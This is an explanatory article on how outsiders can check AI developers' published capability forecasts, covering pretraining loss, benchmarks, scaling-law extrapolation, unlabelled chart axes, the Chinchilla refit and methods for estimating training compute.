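# Independent verification of capability forecasts reported by AI developers

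## What developers forecast and what they withhold

A capability forecast is a statement by an AI developer, made before anyone knows the result, of how well a model will perform on a stated measure. Developers make such forecasts about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the biggest training runs cost too much to repeat if the results are poor. Developers keep some forecasts private and publish others as a chart, in which a smooth curve runs through the results of several small models and close to the result of a large new one. Independent verification means checking, from outside the company, whether such a chart supports the claims that come with it. Verifiers usually lack some of the numbers they need, and what they can check depends on which ones are missing.

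### What the charts measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying two decimal numbers is one such operation. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second does about 10²² in four months, so ten thousand such chips do about 10²⁶.

Models read text in tokens, which are often shorter than a word. One model might split "forecasting" into "forecast" and "ing", while another keeps it whole. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The error is 0.69 if that probability was a half and 1.39 if it was a quarter. Pretraining loss, which developers also call log-perplexity,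 is the average error over the whole text, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Because loss is an average per token, it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 80, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.8 and the one that splits it into 80 tokens has a loss of 1.0. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) lists this and differences in data and training method among the reasons loss figures are hard to compare across model families.

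Loss also depends on the test text. Developers use held-out data, meaning text or tasks that they keep out of training, so that a model cannot score well by memorizing the test. OpenAI has used its internal code for this since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Private code is unlikely to have slipped into the training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test.

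A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A typical example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that guessing earns 25%, that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Scores cannot legitimately go much above 93%, it says, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A benchmark score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompts, tools and computing time that the tester gives the model, so two honest testers can get different scores from the same model.

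Since each benchmark is informative for only a few years, researchers combine many of them into a capability index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assigns each model one number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how quickly scores on it rise as capability increases. An S-shaped curve then links capability to expected score. Two models that share no test can be compared through a third that took both tests. Suppose model A scored 70% on an easy test, model B scored 70% on a hard one, and model C took both and scored 95% and 40%. C beat A on the easy test and lost to B on the hard one, so B ranks above A. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes an index built this way, which puts OpenAI's o1 at about 143 and its successor o3 at about 147, with a margin of one to two points either way.

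A time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure as they improve.

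Models with the same pretraining loss can differ in capability. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but The Rupture Brief notes that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from later training, which pretraining loss does not measure. An accurate forecast of loss may therefore leave out most of what a customer or regulator cares about.

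### From small runs to a large one

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the computing power, data or size used to train it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a common form:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the final loss of a model trained with that much compute. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by b. The multiplier a scales that term. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, since some of any text is unpredictable.

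In an invented example, training runs of 10²⁰, 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP reach losses of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8. A curve with a = 800, b = −0.15 and c = 0.6 passes through all three points. The part of the loss above the floor of 0.6 halves with each 100-fold increase in compute, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. Another 100-fold increase brings it to 0.1, so the forecast loss for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 0.7. The extrapolation factor, which is the compute of the forecast model divided by that of the largest model behind the forecast, is 100.

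This forecast is less secure than it looks. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so some version of the curve would pass exactly through any three points that fall and flatten in this way, and the perfect fit is not evidence that the forecast is right. If the largest of the three small runs had by chance come out at 0.83 instead of 0.80, the fitted floor would move from 0.60 to 0.70 and the forecast from 0.70 to about 0.76. The error in the forecast would be nearly twice the error in the run. Additional runs reduce this problem, which is why an outsider wants to know how many there were and how large.

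### Three claims that look alike on a chart

A curve fitted to finished models describes past results. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight segments to the losses of existing OpenAI models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, so they could choose where to put the bend after seeing the data. This is legitimate, but a close fit of this sort shows only that the formula is flexible enough to match the data, and readers easily mistake it for a successful prediction.

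A prediction made before a training run is valuable because it can turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss counts as one, although OpenAI made it shortly after the run started, because it used no partial results. This holds only if the result could not have influenced the forecast, and an outsider needs some proof of the date to be sure of that.

Projecting a trend to a calendar date also requires assumptions about how fast compute will grow and methods will improve. The scaling law above predicts the loss at 10²⁶ FLOP, but not when anyone will use that much compute. The hundredfold increase takes a little over three years if a developer's compute grows fourfold each year, and two years if it grows tenfold. Better methods can bring the date forward, and Ho and colleagues estimate that each year developers need about six times less compute to reach the same capability. A projected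 date can therefore be wrong even if the scaling law holds, for example because a developer runs short of money. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives such a date in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. OpenAI also gives a date, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), when it suggests that an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

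A developer may know a model's loss in advance and still have little idea what the model will be able to do. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's loss with high accuracy. That same year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called predicting a new model's capabilities "a fun guessing game", a remark that *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) quotes to argue against relying on capability forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained about OpenAI's recent loss figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

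### What outsiders do not see

Four omissions are common, and each blocks a different check.

Developers often leave units off the axes of their charts or use relative ones. OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own. Readers can still test the shape of the curve, because dividing every compute figure by the same number changes a but not b or c. But they cannot compare the curve with another developer's, or with an independent estimate of the compute. Removing the numbers from the vertical axis does more harm, because readers cannot tell whether a point that looks close to the line missed by 0.01 or by 0.1. A familiar name on the axis can also mislead. Anthropic's internal index adapts Epoch AI's method but relies mostly on private benchmarks, and a reference page titled *Epoch AI* warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

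Without the test data, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, check for test items that leaked into training, or run a rival's model on the same text.

Without the compute figures, an outsider cannot work out the extrapolation factor, and so cannot tell a bold forecast from a safe one. Predicting the capabilities of a model twice the size of the last is much easier than predicting those of one a thousand times larger. Missing compute figures also rule out a consistency check that Belfield (2025) describes in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*. Scaling laws relate the length of a run, its compute, the size of its dataset and the expected capability, so agreement among the four makes each more credible, and a mismatch is a reason to investigate. Of the things developers withhold, the evidence is strongest for compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency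 Index* (2025), which scores developers' disclosures annually, lists training data and training compute among the topics on which companies are most opaque. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index had added new questions and companies, so the two scores are not fully comparable. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

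Omitted runs are the hardest to detect, because outsiders may not know they exist. In the invented example, suppose there was a fourth run, at 10²³ FLOP, with a loss of 0.95 where the curve gives 0.88. If the developer leaves it out, the chart shows a perfect fit. The developer may have a good reason to exclude the run, such as a hardware fault, but it may also be the only evidence that the formula does not hold. To check whether the developer chose the runs to fit the curve, outsiders would need a full list of runs, with a reason for each exclusion.

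### Why developers keep the numbers back

Developers have a serious case for secrecy. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size, hardware, compute or data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Belfield explains the commercial reasons. Compute is a large part of the cost of a model, so disclosing it lets competitors infer both spending and likely performance. Training dates hint at release dates, which a rival may then try to beat. Datasets may reflect expensive deals with rights-holders. They may also contain scraped copyrighted material, and Belfield notes the allegation that developers withhold details because disclosure would supply evidence for lawsuits.

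The safety argument for withholding information is that anything that helps competitors catch up also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic gave this kind of reason in 2026, when it let METR, a non-profit evaluator, study how far AI was accelerating its research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". There is also a technical reason to withhold test sets. Once published, they soon end up in somebody's training data and are no longer held out.

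These arguments are strong for withholding a training method or a private dataset, but weaker for withholding a single total of training compute. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies already know this total and could publish it right away. A count of discarded runs would also give a rival almost nothing. Developers sometimes disclose information even when it helps rivals. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's loss figures while conceding that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". But a developer with a weak chart can give the same reasons for withholding it as a developer with a valuable secret, and outsiders can't tell the two apart.

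### Who relies on the forecasts, and which way they may err

Regulators rely on forecasts for warning. Belfield points out that advance notice of compute and expected capability would let a government know whether a training run will cross a legal threshold, and would give outside testers time to prepare. Safety planners need more than notice because their usual plan, as Barnett and Thiergart describe it, is to watch for milder abilities that should appear before dangerous ones, and to stop when the milder ones appear. This works only if the gap between the two leaves enough time to act, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart found no method for predicting the gap and no track record of accurate forecasts.

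Investors now read developers' forecasts too. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as AI that improves AI, and puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Spending on that scale makes sense only if later models are much more capable than present ones. Rival developers also read each other's disclosures, and Anthropic responded to OpenAI's loss figures with its own within two weeks. Outside forecasters use whatever information becomes available. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier after METR's study of Anthropic, although they could not see most of the study's best evidence.

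These audiences give developers reasons to err in opposite directions. A developer seeking capital benefits from confidently forecasting rapid progress, while safety duties encourage it to forecast less. Some developers have published safety frameworks that, according to the industry body Frontier Model Forum, name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. A developer faces extra work and perhaps delay if it expects its next model to have such a capability, but not if it expects the model to fall just short. Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits tied to loss would strengthen the incentive to understate capabilities, because each lab would measure itself on its own private code and could stay under the limit for longer by reporting a worse loss than its true one.

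The same company can be under pressure to overstate its progress to shareholders and to understate dangerous capabilities to regulators. It can respond to both without making a false statement, by showing shareholders a rising capability index and giving regulators a low forecast for a specific dangerous skill. This does not prove that any developer has distorted its figures. But an outsider who assumes hype and lowers every forecast will make the worst errors where a developer has understated a danger.

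## Working out what a published chart claims

Before checking a chart, a verifier has to turn it into a statement that could be false. An example is "A curve fitted to runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP predicts a loss of 0.70 at 10²⁶ FLOP, give or take 0.02", which a loss of 0.75 would refute. "Performance improves smoothly with compute" is hard to refute because almost any rising set of points fits it.

Stating what a published chart claims takes nine pieces of information. The measure is the quantity on the vertical axis, including the elicitation used to obtain it, and the test data are the text or tasks that produced it. The predictor is the quantity on the horizontal axis, with the formula that links it to the measure. The range fitted runs from the smallest to the largest model used to fit the curve, and the extrapolation factor is how far the forecast model is beyond the largest of these. The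 date fixed is the date after which the developer could no longer change the forecast. The uncertainty is the margin of error the developer stated in advance. The last two are what the developer left out and what the outcome was.

The measure needs the most care, because one model can have several scores on the same test. OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students. The model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% using the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and 93% when a scoring program chose from 1,000 answers.

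Some measures follow compute more closely than others. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of models on multiple-choice questions. For each question in a science set, they correlated training compute with the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the right answer. The correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they measured the right answer's probability relative to the wrong options, the share fell to 40%, and plain accuracy followed compute less closely still. This is because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. A model might raise the right answer's probability from 30% to 40% but a wrong answer's from 25% to 45%, and so lose a mark. Accuracy is therefore harder to forecast than loss, and a verifier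 should not treat success in forecasting one as evidence for a forecast of the other.

The table fills in the fields for OpenAI's two forecasts about GPT-4 and for its chart of o1's accuracy against training compute.

| Field | GPT-4, loss | GPT-4, coding | o1, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Final loss | Average logarithm of the pass rate | Share of problems solved with one attempt |
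| Test data | OpenAI's internal code (private) | Part of HumanEval (public) | AIME (public) |
| Predictor | Training compute, power law with a floor | Training compute, power law without a floor | Compute for reinforcement learning, no formula |
| Range fitted | Up to 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute | Up to 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute | No fit; points span a factor of about 100 |
| Extrapolation factor | At least 10,000 | At least 1,000 | None |
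| Date fixed | Shortly after training began | Before training ended | Not a forecast |
| Uncertainty | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Left out | List of runs, absolute compute | 15 hardest problems, charts for five of six groups, absolute compute | All numbers on the compute axis |
| Outcome | "High accuracy" | Close for the group shown, too high for the easiest group | Nothing to compare |

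### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

The forecast of GPT-4's loss is almost testable. OpenAI claims that a power law with a floor, fitted to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, predicts the model's final loss on private code to within some margin. But OpenAI never states the margin, and without one, no result could show the forecast to be wrong. Readers who want to know the error have to measure it from the figure.

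Even the extrapolation factor takes some interpretation. The report describes the smaller models as using "at most 10,000x less compute", which literally sets a minimum on their compute, though OpenAI presumably meant a maximum. Readers can resolve such ambiguities by checking the relative figures on the horizontal axis.

OpenAI made this forecast to test its training software. A run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company wanted methods that behave the same way at every scale. It chose to forecast loss because loss is less noisy than other measures. An accurate forecast is good evidence that the methods worked as intended.

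The coding forecast is closer to what outsiders care about. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems in the Python language, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI found an approximate power law for a group of problems P:

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

The left side is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over the problems in the group. It is zero if the model always succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. The constants α and k are positive, so the right side shrinks as compute C grows. If k were 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the right side. A model that solved each problem a quarter of the time would then solve each one half the time.

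The power law forecasts an average of the logarithms of the solve rates, while developers usually advertise the ordinary average. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the ordinary average is 50%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 30%. GPT-4's published HumanEval score of 67.0% was therefore not the number that the power law forecast.

The logarithm is also why some problems were left out. If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, and zero has no finite logarithm. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, estimating the rate takes tens of thousands of attempts. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts, and it dropped the 15 hardest. The statistical reason is sound, but the method cannot forecast an ability that the small models lack altogether, which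 is the case that worries safety planners most.

OpenAI sorted the remaining 149 problems into six groups by how hard the smaller models found them, and plotted the third easiest. An average group would have about 25 problems, or 15% of the benchmark. The forecast for the plotted group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that forecasts for the other five were almost as accurate, with one main exception: GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems. It gives no figures for these five groups, so an outsider can check the plotted success but not the four near-successes or the size of the miss. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the miss. It also reports a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models did worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

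A thousandfold extrapolation was ambitious by later standards. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), researchers forecast the same kind of quantity, the negative logarithm of a pass rate, from successively smaller models. Their forecasts were reliable only when the largest model in the fit had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, and even then the error levelled off at around 10%. If the true pass rate is 50%, a 10% error in its negative logarithm puts the forecast between about 47% and 54%. These figures come from other models and may not apply to OpenAI's, but they suggest what margin of error a developer might reasonably state.

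OpenAI says it registered the HumanEval predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. It does not name any outside body that received a copy. Readers have only the company's word for the date, which registration with a third party would have proved.

### The o1 chart

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included two plots of accuracy on AIME. One shows accuracy rising with training compute. Here that means the compute used for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and learns from the results. The other shows accuracy rising with test-time compute, which the model uses while answering. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute, and neither axis has numbers.

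According to the caption, performance "smoothly improves" with both kinds of compute. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that more of either consistently improved performance. If these claims are taken literally, a single clear fall in accuracy would refute them, but a gain of one point for a millionfold increase in compute would satisfy them. A useful claim would also state how much accuracy rises for a given increase in compute.

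In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked out the scale of a chart that plots accuracy against training compute and test-time compute, with no numbers on the compute axes. He noticed that both axes cover almost exactly a hundredfold range, and a later version of the chart with relative figures confirmed this. Over that range, training compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while test-time compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase was therefore worth about 16 points in training and 30 points at test time. Later data could contradict estimates like these. The training line also has to bend before it reaches 100%, which at 16 points per tenfold increase would take little more than another hundredfold increase in compute.

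### What hidden axes conceal

Ord could recover a slope because the chart contained more information than it appeared to. The scaling law L(C) = aC^b + c determines how much an outsider can recover from other charts. Here, b sets how fast loss falls and c is the loss floor.

Suppose a developer divides every compute figure by an undisclosed constant K, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's own compute, and plots x = C/K. Substituting C = Kx gives

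L = a(Kx)^b + c = (aK^b)x^b + c

If a chart plots compute C divided by a constant K, a curve of the form aC^b + c keeps the same b and c, and only the multiplier changes, from a to aK^b. A fit to the published points will therefore recover b and c. The extrapolation factor is also unchanged, because K cancels when one compute figure is divided by another.

Hiding the loss scale costs more. Suppose the developer plots y = pL + q, where p is an unknown positive number and q is any unknown number. Switching from loss per token to loss per word on the same text would change p, and starting the axis at an unmarked height would change q. Then

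y = (pa)C^b + (pc + q)

Only b can be recovered from the chart. The fitted floor is pc + q, so a reader who doesn't know p and q can't work out c. An outsider can't state a miss in units of loss, but can compare it with another distance on the same chart. For example, if the largest of the small runs had a loss of 0.80, the forecast was 0.70 and the result was 0.72, then the miss is a fifth of the expected fall, whatever p and q are.

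On a logarithmic compute axis, dividing by K only slides the points sideways. An unknown stretch is worse. If the position along the axis is u = s·log C + t, with s and t both unknown, the scaling law becomes

L = Ae^((b/s)u) + c

where A is a new constant. A fit now yields the ratio b/s and cannot separate b from s. Take the earlier invented runs, with losses of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8, and plot them at equal distances along an axis without numbers. The part of the loss above the floor of 0.6 halves with each step. If a step is a tenfold increase in compute, b is −0.30. If it is a hundredfold increase, b is −0.15, and if it is a thousandfold increase, b is −0.10. The extrapolation factor for a forecast one step further on is equally uncertain, at 10, 100 or 1,000. The floor is still readable as long as the loss axis has numbers.

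When the axis has an unknown stretch and the loss scale is also unknown, a reader can recover the curve's shape but not b or c. If the curve is a power law with a floor, each fall in loss over equal steps along the axis is still the same fraction of the fall before it. Testing this takes at least four equally spaced points, which give three falls and so two fractions to compare.

The same reasoning applies to charts like o1's, where accuracy forms a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The line stays straight whether the axis is shifted or stretched, but stretching changes its slope. Readers can sometimes work out the stretch from the tick marks, because on a logarithmic axis the marks for 2, 3, 4 and so on get closer together before each power of ten, and the pattern repeats with every tenfold increase.

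The shape of a curve is weak evidence on its own, because very different methods can produce it. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) compares o1's test-time results with those of a brute-force method, in which a model tries each problem up to thousands of times and keeps its best answer. Brute force also gives a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. The essay guesses that o1 does better than brute force but finds little evidence for this in the chart. It suggests that developers plot brute-force and human results alongside their own, and that they compare new and old models over overlapping ranges of compute.

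### Two later charts

When OpenAI launched o1's successor, o3, in April 2025, it plotted both models' AIME accuracy against compute on one chart. Like the GPT-4 charts, it shows only relative compute, with the final o3 at ten times o1, but its slope can still be read. Ord finds that accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, or between 15 and 16 points per tenfold increase, which is close to the slope of the o1 training chart. The agreement is encouraging, although Ord had both charts and was not making a prediction.

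The gap in the o3 chart is in the predictor field. The presenters did not say whether "compute" meant reinforcement learning alone or all of training. The difference is large, because including pretraining would add an unknown amount to every figure and so change the ratios between them. In Ord's example, compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold, but total training compute grows only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute for pretraining, an increase of about 9%. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the axis most likely shows reinforcement learning alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart has a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scores about 25%. That score would be implausible for a model with so little training in total. The inference is persuasive, but OpenAI could have removed the doubt by specifying the type of compute on the axis label.

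A harder case is Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026). *Introducing Muse Spark* says that reinforcement learning now delivers "smooth, predictable gains", and it plots success rates against compute measured in training steps, each of which is one round of updates to the model. If every step used the same amount of compute, counting steps would be the same as dividing compute by an unknown constant, and the slope would not change.

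Meta says that on some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then compressed its reasoning, and later extended it again. Longer reasoning takes more compute, so a late training step may use more or less compute than an early one. Converting steps to compute may therefore do more than shift or evenly stretch the axis, and a line that is straight when plotted against steps may be curved when plotted against compute. The points stay in the same order, since each further step adds some compute.

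One of Meta's plots shows success on the training problems, and the other uses held-out tasks that Meta does not name. Meta also gives no forecast made before the run, so "predictable" here describes how regular the finished curve looks. According to Fortune (2026), Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder" on which each generation validates the last. A company that works this way would have a natural opportunity to publish a forecast for each new model before training it. As published, the held-out plot supports only the claim that Muse Spark's accuracy on some unseen tasks rose during training.

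## Estimating hidden compute and refitting published curves

A published figure sometimes contains most of the data missing from the paper's text. The best-known case is the paper on Chinchilla, a language model from the AI company DeepMind. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and later developers took from this work a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per parameter.

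### Refitting the Chinchilla curve

One of the team's three methods was to fit a formula for the final loss L:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss floor, the second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The paper gave values for the five constants and plotted the runs, but outsiders had no table of losses for refitting the formula.

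In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI rebuilt the table from a figure that showed each run as a coloured dot. The dot's position gave the model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. They converted the PDF containing the figure to a format that stores each dot's exact coordinates and colour code. They then used the axis labels to turn coordinates into sizes and compute, and the colour bar to turn colours into losses. The bar had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. One axis had no tick marks, so they assumed that the middle of each label marked its value.

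This gave them 245 runs. Five had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute, apparently because they were trained on very little text for their size. The team left these out of the main fit and checked that including them did not change the conclusions. They then followed the original fitting procedure, in which software starts from many guesses at the five constants and adjusts each guess until the fit stops improving.

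| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (floor) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The fivefold gap in B is not statistically significant, because the data determine B so poorly. The differences in E and β are significant, and they matter for forecasting. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, about the size of Chinchilla, the original constants give a loss of 1.92 and the refitted ones 1.97. With ten times as many parameters and tokens, the forecasts are 1.81 and 1.89, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.08.

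The team also checked whether chance could explain the disagreement. They refitted the formula 4,000 times, each time to 240 runs drawn at random from their 240 with repeats allowed, to see how much the constants varied. The probability of a difference as large as theirs was below 10⁻⁴⁸. This rules out bad luck in which runs they recovered, but not a systematic mistake in reading the figure.

The original fit's margins of error were better evidence that the fit was at fault. The formula implies that the best model size grows as C^a, where C is compute and a = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues reported a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. The refit gave an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the reported width. Since margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of runs, matching the reported precision would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or some 600,000. The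 original team had probably made fewer than 500. Anyone could have noticed this problem without recovering the data.

One of the lead authors then explained that their software had minimized the average error across runs instead of the sum. The average is hundreds of times smaller, so the remaining improvements fell below the software's stopping threshold and it stopped early. It also stopped early when the team calculated the margins of error, so the constants barely moved from their starting values and looked far more certain than they were.

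A second problem was rounding. The paper printed β as 0.28, but a comment in its publicly available source file gave 0.2849. For a model trained on 10¹¹ tokens, rounding β raises the data term from about 0.30 to 0.34. Besiroglu and colleagues discovered the rounding only after publishing a first version of their critique, and it accounted for most of the visible misfit. A verifier who tests a formula using its printed constants may therefore mistake rounding error for a poor fit.

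The refit supported Chinchilla's main finding. It implied about 20 tokens per parameter, which agreed with the team's other two methods, whereas the misfitted formula had implied about 70. But the ratio becomes more uncertain at larger scales, and for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40.

### How much a refit can settle

Refitting assumes that the inputs are right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the sizes that the Chinchilla paper listed for 50 models with the sizes that a standard formula gives for their designs. The two differed for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. Switching between the two sets did not meaningfully change the fitted law.

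They then distorted the model sizes on purpose. Multiplying every size by the same number left the exponent α almost unchanged, for the same reason that dividing compute by a hidden constant does. Adding the same number of parameters to every model, or subtracting it, changed α much more. Shifts of up to 40 million parameters gave values of α from 0.20 to 0.48, because adding 40 million nearly doubles the smallest model but barely changes the largest. Such a shift can occur when one team counts the parameters that store a model's vocabulary and another does not. A verifier should therefore worry less about the size of an error than about whether it affects small and large models differently.

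Even with perfect inputs, more than one curve may fit the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) reanalyzed four published sets of runs, including the Chinchilla reconstruction and data from Meta's Llama 3. They fitted each set in the standard way, searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

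Part of that spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better software does not remove all of it. On artificial data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed about 75-fold in compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole range of forecasts. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates how well any curve in each box could fit, and discards the boxes where no curve could fit well enough. A related search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among the remaining curves. A verifier who has recovered points from a chart could do the same to learn whether a developer's forecast was the only reasonable one from its data or one of many.

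The data points behind a published curve are often unavailable. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 stated a numerical law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 supplied their analysis code, and 17 supplied the scores or the models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted compute or parameters. Most papers that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50, and one law was fitted to only four. Several teams reported dropping their smallest models, early results or outliers before fitting, and others may have done so without saying so. Research papers are meant to inform other researchers, so a company's product announcement is likely to leave out more.

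Li and colleagues also refitted three datasets while changing one choice at a time, and every choice they tried affected the result. When they started the search from the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported, the software returned almost the same constants, although a search from 4,500 different starting points found a better fit. A verifier who starts from the developer's constants is therefore likely to confirm them, even if other constants fit better.

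### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, describes two main methods for a developer that does not disclose its compute. The first counts operations. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from the token takes about twice as many again, which makes six in total:

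compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If a model splits its work among specialized parts and uses only some of them for each token, only the parameters in use count. The second method starts from the hardware:

compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, is typically 30–50% in large runs because chips spend time waiting for data. Epoch AI applies this method to OpenAI's early image model iGPT-L, which took about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.35 × 10²² FLOP at 50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since that avoids guessing the utilisation.

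When both methods are possible, their results can be checked against each other. Suppose a developer says that it trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The first method gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer used 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second for 40 days, the chips could have performed at most 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so their utilisation would have been about 35%, which is normal. If the developer had claimed 15 days, the utilisation would have to be 93%, and at least one of the figures would almost certainly be wrong.

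For most leading models, outsiders have to guess several of these quantities. Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three grades, each with a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time: within a factor of 3 either way for "confident", 10 for "likely", and 31 for "speculative". Its GPT-4 estimate is graded speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

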